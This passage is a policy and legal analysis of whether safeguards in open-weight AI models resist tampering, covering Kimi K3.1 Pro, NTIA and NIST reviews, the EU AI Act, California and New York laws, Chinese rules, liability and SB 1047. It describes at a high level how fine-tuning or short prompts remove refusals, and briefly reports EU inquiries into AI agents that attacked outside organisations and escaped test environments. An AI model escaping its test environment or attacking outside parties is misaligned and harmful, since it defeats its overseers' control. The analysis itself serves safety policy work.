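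The word "absolute" also makes the aim less strict than it may appear. It suggests a comparison with the best models of any kind, including closed ones that attackers can use only under supervision. A model could be by far the best hacking tool anyone can download and still not extend that frontier. Moonshot could therefore meet its aim while adding considerable marginal risk.

Refusals offer little extra protection, since Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine later found them easy to bypass (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

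### The case for imperfect safeguards and partial disclosure

A claim of tamper resistance gives false assurance only when someone relies on more protection than the safeguard provides. A safeguard that fails against experts can still be worth having. Qi and colleagues note that methods such as TAR may make some attacks harder, and that even a safeguard that survives only a customer's innocent fine-tuning would be useful progress.

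Moonshot's filter may have this kind of value. When run unchanged, K3.1 Pro fails twice as often on the exploit test as the unfiltered version would have. To recover the lost ability, an attacker would have to find suitable training material and pay to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which takes far more computing power than retraining an 8-billion-parameter one. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Keeping the model's general coding skills preserves much of that benefit.

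Moonshot also disclosed more than most of its rivals. It published the unfiltered version's score, which let outsiders calculate how little of the gain the filter had removed. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account frank and unusual for a product launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights came out. Outsiders can still test only the filtered model, so they cannot verify the 90.5% that Moonshot reported for the unfiltered one.

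Few other developers offer such a comparison. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduced software for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were comprehensively evaluating their models after safeguard removal. Meta, for example, generally did not report numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. If critics treated Moonshot's incomplete disclosure more harshly than another company's silence, developers would learn to publish nothing. It would be better to ask Moonshot to run the missing test, which should be relatively easy because the company already has the removed material, the exploit test and the unfiltered model's score for comparison.

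### What an honest claim must state

Safe makers have long had to be specific about such claims. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools. People don't take the rating to mean that the safe can't be opened. Qi and colleagues recommend that AI developers likewise name the attacks a safeguard is meant to resist, then test it with attacks designed specifically to break it.

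A claim of tamper resistance should state the type of tampering, because resistance to one type is little evidence of resistance to another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. A safeguard might therefore pass every fine-tuning test and still offer little protection against these other methods.

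A claim of tamper resistance should include the whole attack budget, not only the number of training steps. It should also include how many times the testers ran each attack and the best result from any run. Testers should measure the model throughout an attack, not only at the end, because a dangerous ability can return halfway through and then fade as further training damages the model. An attacker would stop before the ability faded. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing safeguards, can reveal such an ability because it monitors the model throughout fine-tuning.

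Two more scores make the results interpretable. The first is for the same model without the safeguard, which shows how much there was to recover. The other is for useful abilities, because a safeguard that ruins the model will look durable for the wrong reason. TAR and Kimi K3.1 Pro each came with part of this information:

| What the claim should state | TAR | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that the safeguard limits | Answering questions related to weapons | Exploiting software flaws |
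| Type of tampering tested | Fine-tuning | No published test |
| Size of the largest attack | 5,000 steps | No published test |
| Result of the most successful attack | Disclosed, but averaged with the others in the main results | No published test |
| Score without the safeguard | Published | Published |
| Effect on useful abilities | Measured on too few tasks | Many scores published, but for the filtered model |

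A developer should also state whether its decision to publish the model depended on the safeguard. If it did, outsiders need to know the limit the model had to stay below. They can ignore weaknesses in the safeguard if the developer would have published without it.

A complete claim for K3.1 Pro, using invented figures, might be that three outside teams each had one month, $200,000 of computing power and the material that Moonshot had removed. They made 15 attempts at fine-tuning, and the best raised the exploit score from 81% to 88%, but they did not try other kinds of tampering. With a limit of 85%, Moonshot would have had to keep the weights private after such a result.

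## Removable safeguards in government reviews of open-weight AI

Governments have also had to decide how much it matters that people can remove a model's safeguards. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of AI models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, received 332 public comments and published its advice, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The advice was not binding on developers or the government.

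Biden's order covered large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. NTIA was therefore reviewing models for what they could do after modification.

### What NTIA found about removal

NTIA accepted that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and share the altered copy, which limits the safeguards' value. It cited an experiment similar to one by Lermen and colleagues, in which removing the safeguards from a smaller Llama 2 model also cost less than $200. The provider of a closed model can screen customers' fine-tuning data or add safety examples to it, but NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

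It also considered a release infeasible to reverse. The French company Mistral had published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

NTIA gave durable safeguards only brief attention. It thought that weakening a model before release, so that it was less able to produce dangerous information, might help, but that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards worked. None of its recommendations made release depend on such a safeguard.

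### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, and counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

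Removable safeguards matter a lot for the first condition because they are one of the main differences between open-weight and closed models. They matter much less for the third because people can also remove the safeguards from older open-weight models. In the hypothetical hacking example above, the new model with its safeguards removed raised an attacker's success rate by 26 percentage points over having no AI, but only 6 of those points would meet all three conditions. An agency can therefore accept that safeguards are removable and still find that a release adds little risk.

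NTIA cautioned that this does not make it wise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

The evidence available in 2024 did not show much added risk. NTIA concluded that no model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It found that the added risk of hacking was unclear. Most studies had examined models that were already public, so they revealed little about future ones. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

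That warning could equally support restricting weights early, since nobody can reverse a release. NTIA considered options including bans, export controls, licences and compulsory staged release. It thought restrictions could hold back safety research, push investment abroad and achieve little if other countries continued to publish weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the publication of weights.

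NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, which would have made it harder for the government to understand the risks. It recommended that the government actively monitor the risks and keep the option of restrictions if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. NTIA acknowledged that the United States could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, although the plan depended on its ability to do both.

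### The indicators and who has watched them

NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have at least one indicator, a threshold for that indicator and a set of possible responses. An appendix gives the example of AI helping a domestic attacker make a weapon. Its two indicators are how much education the attacker needs when using the model and how easily the attacker can get the materials.

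| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any | Any | Any | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any | Any | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any | Any | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

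"Models" means restricting certain classes of model, including their weights. "Materials" means restricting access to the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling the data customers can use to retrain closed models. "Any" means any of these three.

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cases in NTIA's table, so the agency's preference for monitoring did not rule out strong action later. NTIA offered the table to illustrate the method, not as actual policy.

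Neither indicator measures tamper resistance. A model with durable safeguards might belong in a less worrying column because it would help fewer people. To find out, the assessors would have to have an expert attack the safeguards and then test whether the altered copy helps an average adult.

NTIA also wanted the government to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between the best closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Restrictions work best when imposed before an ability becomes public, so the runway is roughly how long a government has to act. Most commenters who gave estimates in 2024 put it at 6 to 18 months.

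Researchers have since measured this indicator repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year in February 2026, and later measurements that year by Epoch AI, Raschka, AISI and CAISI ranged from about three to eight months. CAISI, like NTIA, is part of the Department of Commerce, so at least one part of the US government has been tracking the gap.

NTIA's review took nine months from Biden's order to publication. If the government began a similar review when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, open-weight models might well match that ability before the review ended. The government would therefore need to set thresholds and responses in advance, as NTIA recommended, but the published measurements of the gap between closed and open-weight models include neither. An agency could be keeping a private list, but developers would then not know which test result might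 lead to restrictions.

### NIST's draft guidance for developers

Biden's order also called for guidance on testing AI models. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, which later became CAISI, published a second draft in January 2025. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary and calls safeguards "often brittle". Several of its recommendations matter especially to a developer that plans to publish weights:

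- Use fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools to draw out a model's abilities, and allow for attackers who have more resources than the testers.
- Ask testers to attack the safeguards with different levels of access, from an API to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which they succeed.
- Obtain evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.
- Consider leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, and a larger one if the possible harm is severe or uncertain.
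- Consider offering the model through an API before publishing its weights.

Together, these recommendations could make tamper resistance the deciding factor in whether a developer releases a dangerous model's weights. If testers cannot misuse the model through an API but can once they have the weights, the developer has evidence for offering a hosted service but not for publishing the weights. NIST advises developers to consider modifying or delaying a release if they cannot adequately manage a risk.

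The draft does not set a precondition for release because it specifies neither an attack budget nor a maximum level of risk. Each developer applies its own risk tolerance. Training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning appear only as one example in a list of possible mitigations.

Open weights would need a large margin of safety because developers cannot improve the safeguard after release. Suppose that removing the safeguard costs three times as much as the richest likely attacker can spend, and the cost halves every year. The margin would disappear after about 19 months. For the margin to last five years, the initial cost would have to be 32 times the attacker's budget.

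According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft of the guidance put more emphasis on marginal risk and was meant to apply proportionately to developers of open models. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of the group's recommendations. The greater emphasis on marginal risk makes it easier to justify publishing a model with weak safeguards if similar models are already available.

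### The US AI Action Plan

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which describes the decision to make a model open or closed as "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan calls for the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. It cites their benefits for privacy and academic research, and their "geostrategic value", because American open models could become global standards.

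These benefits exist whether or not people can remove a model's safeguards. The plan leaves the decision to developers, so they also decide how much it matters that safeguards can be removed. NTIA had supported openness too, but it wanted the government to be ready to override developers if the evidence changed.

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried about China benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. Durable safeguards would do little to prevent this, because a Chinese company could learn from an American model without asking it for anything harmful.

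### Where the *International AI Safety Report* leaves the question

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has broader backing than a national review. Governments began the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report lists the United Kingdom and China among the nominating governments, but not the United States. The advisers gave technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

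Bengio and colleagues treat it as established that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove and that a release cannot be undone. They add that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so weak safeguards on one model can affect others.

They are much less certain about tamper resistance, and call the lack of evidence on how well it prevents real misuse a key gap.

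They also leave open whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing, or receive exemptions. They think the benefits of publishing a model too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They consider it unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies a model and causes harm.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it states firmly that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, including what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model and removing its protections. A developer could meet this condition with safeguards that fail immediately, provided that it had assessed what would happen after they failed.

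Bengio and colleagues describe a wider dilemma for governments, which may adopt ineffective rules if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Waiting is riskier with open weights because releases are permanent.

### European, British and Chinese positions

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared official positions as of July 2025 and found no international consensus on open weights. The EU had just published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. The code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse of open-weight models, so it encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. Built-in safeguards therefore have to make up for the missing monitoring.

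The United Kingdom had no specific framework for advanced open-weight models, and AISI's advice a month later did not bind developers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focused on matters such as content control and intellectual property. The more recent TC260 recommendations address open-source developers directly.

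### Whether the 2024 recommendation still stands

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that allows the US government to examine certain AI models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading companies a framework for the tests. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the framework asks companies to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Submission is voluntary, and American open-weight models are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

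Testing closed models first is consistent with NTIA's advice, since closed models' abilities give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. But NTIA also wanted criteria for choosing which models to test before their weights were published, and it wanted the results made public where possible. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

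Xinhua reported that open-weight models, which are currently exempt, might face review later if their abilities advance sharply. To be useful, that review would have to happen before the developer published the weights, so somebody would need to notice the advance while the model was still private.

Other signals from Washington are mixed. In August, Stan (2026) noted that open-weight AI was missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security (*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

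Federal policy therefore still matches NTIA's advice against restricting weights, but the government has only partly followed NTIA's advice on monitoring. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, but the August framework does not cover American open-weight models.

The evidence behind the advice has also changed. NTIA could reasonably call the added hacking risk unclear in 2024, but two years later GLM-5.3 nearly matched a closed model that Anthropic had kept off general sale. The government can no longer rely on the 2024 finding and would have to weigh the marginal risks and benefits again. The new evidence does not prove that restrictions would now do more good than harm, particularly since American rules could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing GLM-5.3.

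## What the law requires of safeguards in open-weight models

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union, California or China makes tamper resistance a general condition for publishing a model's weights. The EU's AI Act comes closest. A developer that relies on safeguards to justify releasing one of the most advanced models has to show that those safeguards are robust enough, and the code of practice under the Act specifically mentions fine-tuning attacks.

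### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The Act places duties on "providers", who are usually the developers that put a model on the EU market. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as of July 2026. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

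The exemption does not depend on safeguards, so a model with none can qualify. A licence that forbids removing safeguards might disqualify a model, because it restricts modification.

Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU, for example on public health or security. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

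The threshold can also miss important models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so the training took at most about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The presumption therefore probably does not cover the model, although the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

### What the Code of Practice says about fine-tuning

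Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to both open-weight and closed models.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the details in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it has to show the Commission that it complies with the law by other adequate means. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

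Signatories must use safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. A service-level filter may therefore be enough for a closed model but not for one with published weights.

What counts as "sufficiently" in the Code depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because signatories may put a model on the market only if it is. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. They cannot assess only the version they plan to publish, since the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. They must also leave a safety margin in case somebody gets around or disables the safeguards.

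The Code ties the depth of testing to how much the decision depends on a particular safeguard. What a provider would have to show before publishing weights therefore varies with its argument:

| Why the provider considers the risk acceptable | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| The model is not dangerous even without safeguards | Results below its risk limit after testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities, including by fine-tuning |
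| Safeguards keep a dangerous model safe | Evidence that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning by the relevant attackers, and an estimate of how their effectiveness may change |
| Filters and account checks keep a dangerous model safe | No evidence would be enough, because these do not come with the weights |
| The model is about as safe as an existing one | Benchmark scores no higher than the existing model's, apart from harmless small increases, and no other difference that materially raises the risk |

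Tamper resistance is a precondition only in the second row. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss belongs in the first row, so the Code would have required a good worst-case test but not durable safeguards.

The condition in the last row is stricter than an ordinary marginal-risk argument. The existing model must have gone through the Code's full risk process or been on the market before July 2025, and the provider must have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A developer could not use a dangerous open-weight model as the comparison just because attackers already have it. Comparing the new weights with a closed model is also difficult, because the Code treats how a provider releases a model as a possible source of risk.

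### How the missing attack budget affects the result

Testers have to match the abilities of the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios. To see how much this leaves open, suppose that a provider considers a model too dangerous if it scores above 50% on a biology test. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| As released | 10% |
| After a fine-tuning attack costing €10,000 | 30% |
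| After a fine-tuning attack costing €1 million | 62% |

The safeguards pass if the scenario is a lone graduate with €10,000, but the provider has to keep the weights private if it is an organised group with €1 million. Attacks also become cheaper over time, so the graduate may later be able to cause harm on the same budget, and the provider would have to account for this in its safety margin.

The Code is much more specific about theft. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These security duties end when the provider publishes the weights. The same group can then download the model for free and spend the whole €1 million on removing its safeguards, but the Code does not require the safeguards to withstand an attack of that size. A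 regulator setting a minimum standard for tamper resistance could start with this budget.

### What the AI Office sees before release

Signatories explain their decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, describe each safeguard's limitations, and explain why it is robust enough. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For open weights, these might include the publication of an easier way to remove refusals.

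If such a condition arises, the provider has to update the report, but the update does not affect copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

The AI Office does not have to approve a model in advance. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider acting in good faith can delay the full version by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim one. The interim report must justify the decision but can leave the detailed evidence on safeguards for later, so the AI Office might receive that evidence three weeks after the release of an open-weight model became irreversible.

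Outside testing could catch some problems earlier. The Code requires independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also lists staged release as an example of a mitigation, which includes keeping the weights private at first.

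### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models and ordering providers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights these powers are useful mainly before release.

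The AI Office says it prefers technical discussions with providers and uses its formal powers if these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The best-known inquiries so far are about AI agents that attacked outside organisations, not about downloaded weights. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

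The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models to find out what they can do, as part of its response to cybersecurity risks (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*). It needs no legal power to obtain these models, because anyone can download them.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Checking a claim of tamper resistance would take particular effort, since the AI Office would need people who can attack the safeguard. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

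A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and the July 2026 text shows no change to the open-source exemption.

The Omnibus also introduced a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The ban could affect open-weight image generators, whose filters users can often remove, because the Act's broader exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

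### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It is mainly a transparency law, unlike SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Gpt-oss-120b was trained with far fewer operations than that. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

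A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and reviews before deployment whether they are adequate. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer decides how durable its safeguards need to be. If it does not commit in its framework to testing them against fine-tuning, it can comply with the law without doing so.

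SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same disclosures as launching a hosted service. The duty to describe how weights are secured applies only to unreleased weights.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that called its safeguards impossible to remove, knowing that its own testers had removed them, could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a large, broadly trained AI model). A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion by pointing to another open-weight model that gives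 the same dangerous answers.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a dangerous open-weight model, that could have made tamper resistance decisive, because a developer would struggle to argue that the risk was reasonable if anyone could remove the safeguards in minutes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law dropped this prohibition. It instead requires large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it has no separate standard for open weights.

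Federal politicians have tried to override such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order cannot do it alone. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so a broad override may be harder to pass.

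### Binding and voluntary rules in China

China's binding rules focus on services and content. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures put less emphasis on challenges particular to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behaviour.

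A company that runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot clearly has to comply with the measures. It is less clear how far they apply to a developer that only publishes a model for download. The measures do not require the developer's safeguards to survive fine-tuning.

China's technical standards test whether a model refuses, but not whether its refusals withstand tampering. Under a document that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. A model could meet both thresholds and still have its refusals removed the day after its weights are released. The document is not a law, although developers have used it to prepare for the official security assessment.

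Since September 2025, a binding Chinese rule has required services to label AI-generated content and prohibited anyone from maliciously removing or falsifying the labels. The prohibition covers tampering with these labels, but not with the safeguards in a model's weights.

The Chinese documents that deal most directly with open weights are voluntary. They include TC260's recommendations for open-source developers, the risk framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeek's release policy. Z.ai could therefore publish GLM-5.3 after a delay it chose, without having to prove to a regulator that the model's safeguards would last.

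### Who is liable when somebody removes a safeguard

A person who uses an altered model to commit a crime is responsible for it under ordinary criminal law. It is much less clear whether the original developer, or whoever removed the safeguards and shared the altered model, must also compensate the victims.

Under the AI Act, a person who removes a model's safeguards rarely counts as a new provider. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, or about 0.06%. An attack could be hundreds of times larger and still fall below the limit, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply to the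 attacker.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some victims. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available can be liable as its manufacturer. That could include a person who posts a model with its safeguards removed, though the victim would have to identify that person.

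The original developer has several possible defences. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a court would have to decide whether this covers free weights from a company that also sells access to its models. The developer could also argue that the model was safe when it was published and that somebody else created the defect.

A victim could reply that the model was defective from the start, because the developer knew that anyone could cheaply remove the safeguards. If a court agreed, the other person's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. Durable safeguards would then help a developer show that the model was as safe as people could expect, even though no rule requires them. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over negligence.

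American law is no clearer. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so victims have to rely on general state law. In a negligence case, much would depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse and taken reasonable precautions. A criminal's deliberate act can relieve a company of liability for its own mistake, but courts are less likely to accept this when the crime was foreseeable. A developer whose own worst-case test had predicted the attack would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, but could also use the test as evidence that it had taken care.

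Another California law, AB 316, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else caused the harm, which is the argument a developer would most likely make if a third party had removed the model's safeguards.

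## Proposals to make tamper resistance a condition of release

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that could have required developers to show, before publishing a very large model's weights, that other people could not easily make the model dangerous. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### What SB 1047 required for modified copies

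The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model in July 2024, was trained with less than half that much computing, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The bill would therefore have affected later, larger models.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came close to imposing a legal duty of tamper resistance. It counted a dangerous ability even if the ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Before releasing a model with such an ability, the developer needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from making a copy that caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.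 The developer also had to review its safeguards periodically to ensure that users could not "remove or bypass" them.

Wiener weakened these duties in stages, partly in response to open-source developers:

| Version (2024) | What the developer had to do about the danger | Fine-tuned copies it answered for |
|---|---|---|
| May | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous ability | All of them |
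| 5 June | Provide "reasonable assurance" | Those fine-tuned with up to 25% of the original computing |
| 18 June, committee amendments | Provide "reasonable assurance" | Those fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, as passed | Take "reasonable care" | Apparently, those below 3 × 10^25 operations or $10 million |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) doubted that developers could meet the June standard. The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations made developers responsible for a model's safety through fine-tuning that used almost a third as much compute as its original training. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It noted that OpenAI's models began to change their behaviour after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, the safeguards would have had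 to withstand about 20 million times as much fine-tuning as it took to start changing a model's behaviour.

Open-source developers also feared that requiring them to be able to shut down a model would force them to build a kill switch into the weights. The committee limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled. This excluded downloaded copies, so the checks before release became the main protection for open weights.

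In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that developers would still have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", especially for modified copies. They compared this with asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. A week later Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would be liable for a modified copy only if its model had materially helped the attacker. The AI Alliance said the changes did not resolve its concerns about burdens on open-source development.

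The final bill still prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a modified copy would cause critical harm. A developer could have released a model that was harmless without its safeguards, even if those safeguards were weak. The developer of a model that was dangerous without its safeguards would have had to argue that they were hard to remove, or that the risk was reasonable for some other reason.

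The bill implied an attack budget of about $30 million. It held the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost about that much at 2024 prices. However, the wording the California Legislature passed was muddled. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which would exclude almost every known attack. Another part of the bill required tests to address modifications of any size, including the removal of safeguards. A court might have had to decide which part prevailed.

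### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

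Newsom's veto message does not mention open weights, so it gives little indication of whether he would have accepted a narrower condition on them. A rule based on what a model can do without its safeguards would address his objection to regulating models by size. His objection that the bill ignored the settings where models are used is harder to address, because a developer that publishes weights doesn't know where people will run the model.

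### Tiered release and other proposals

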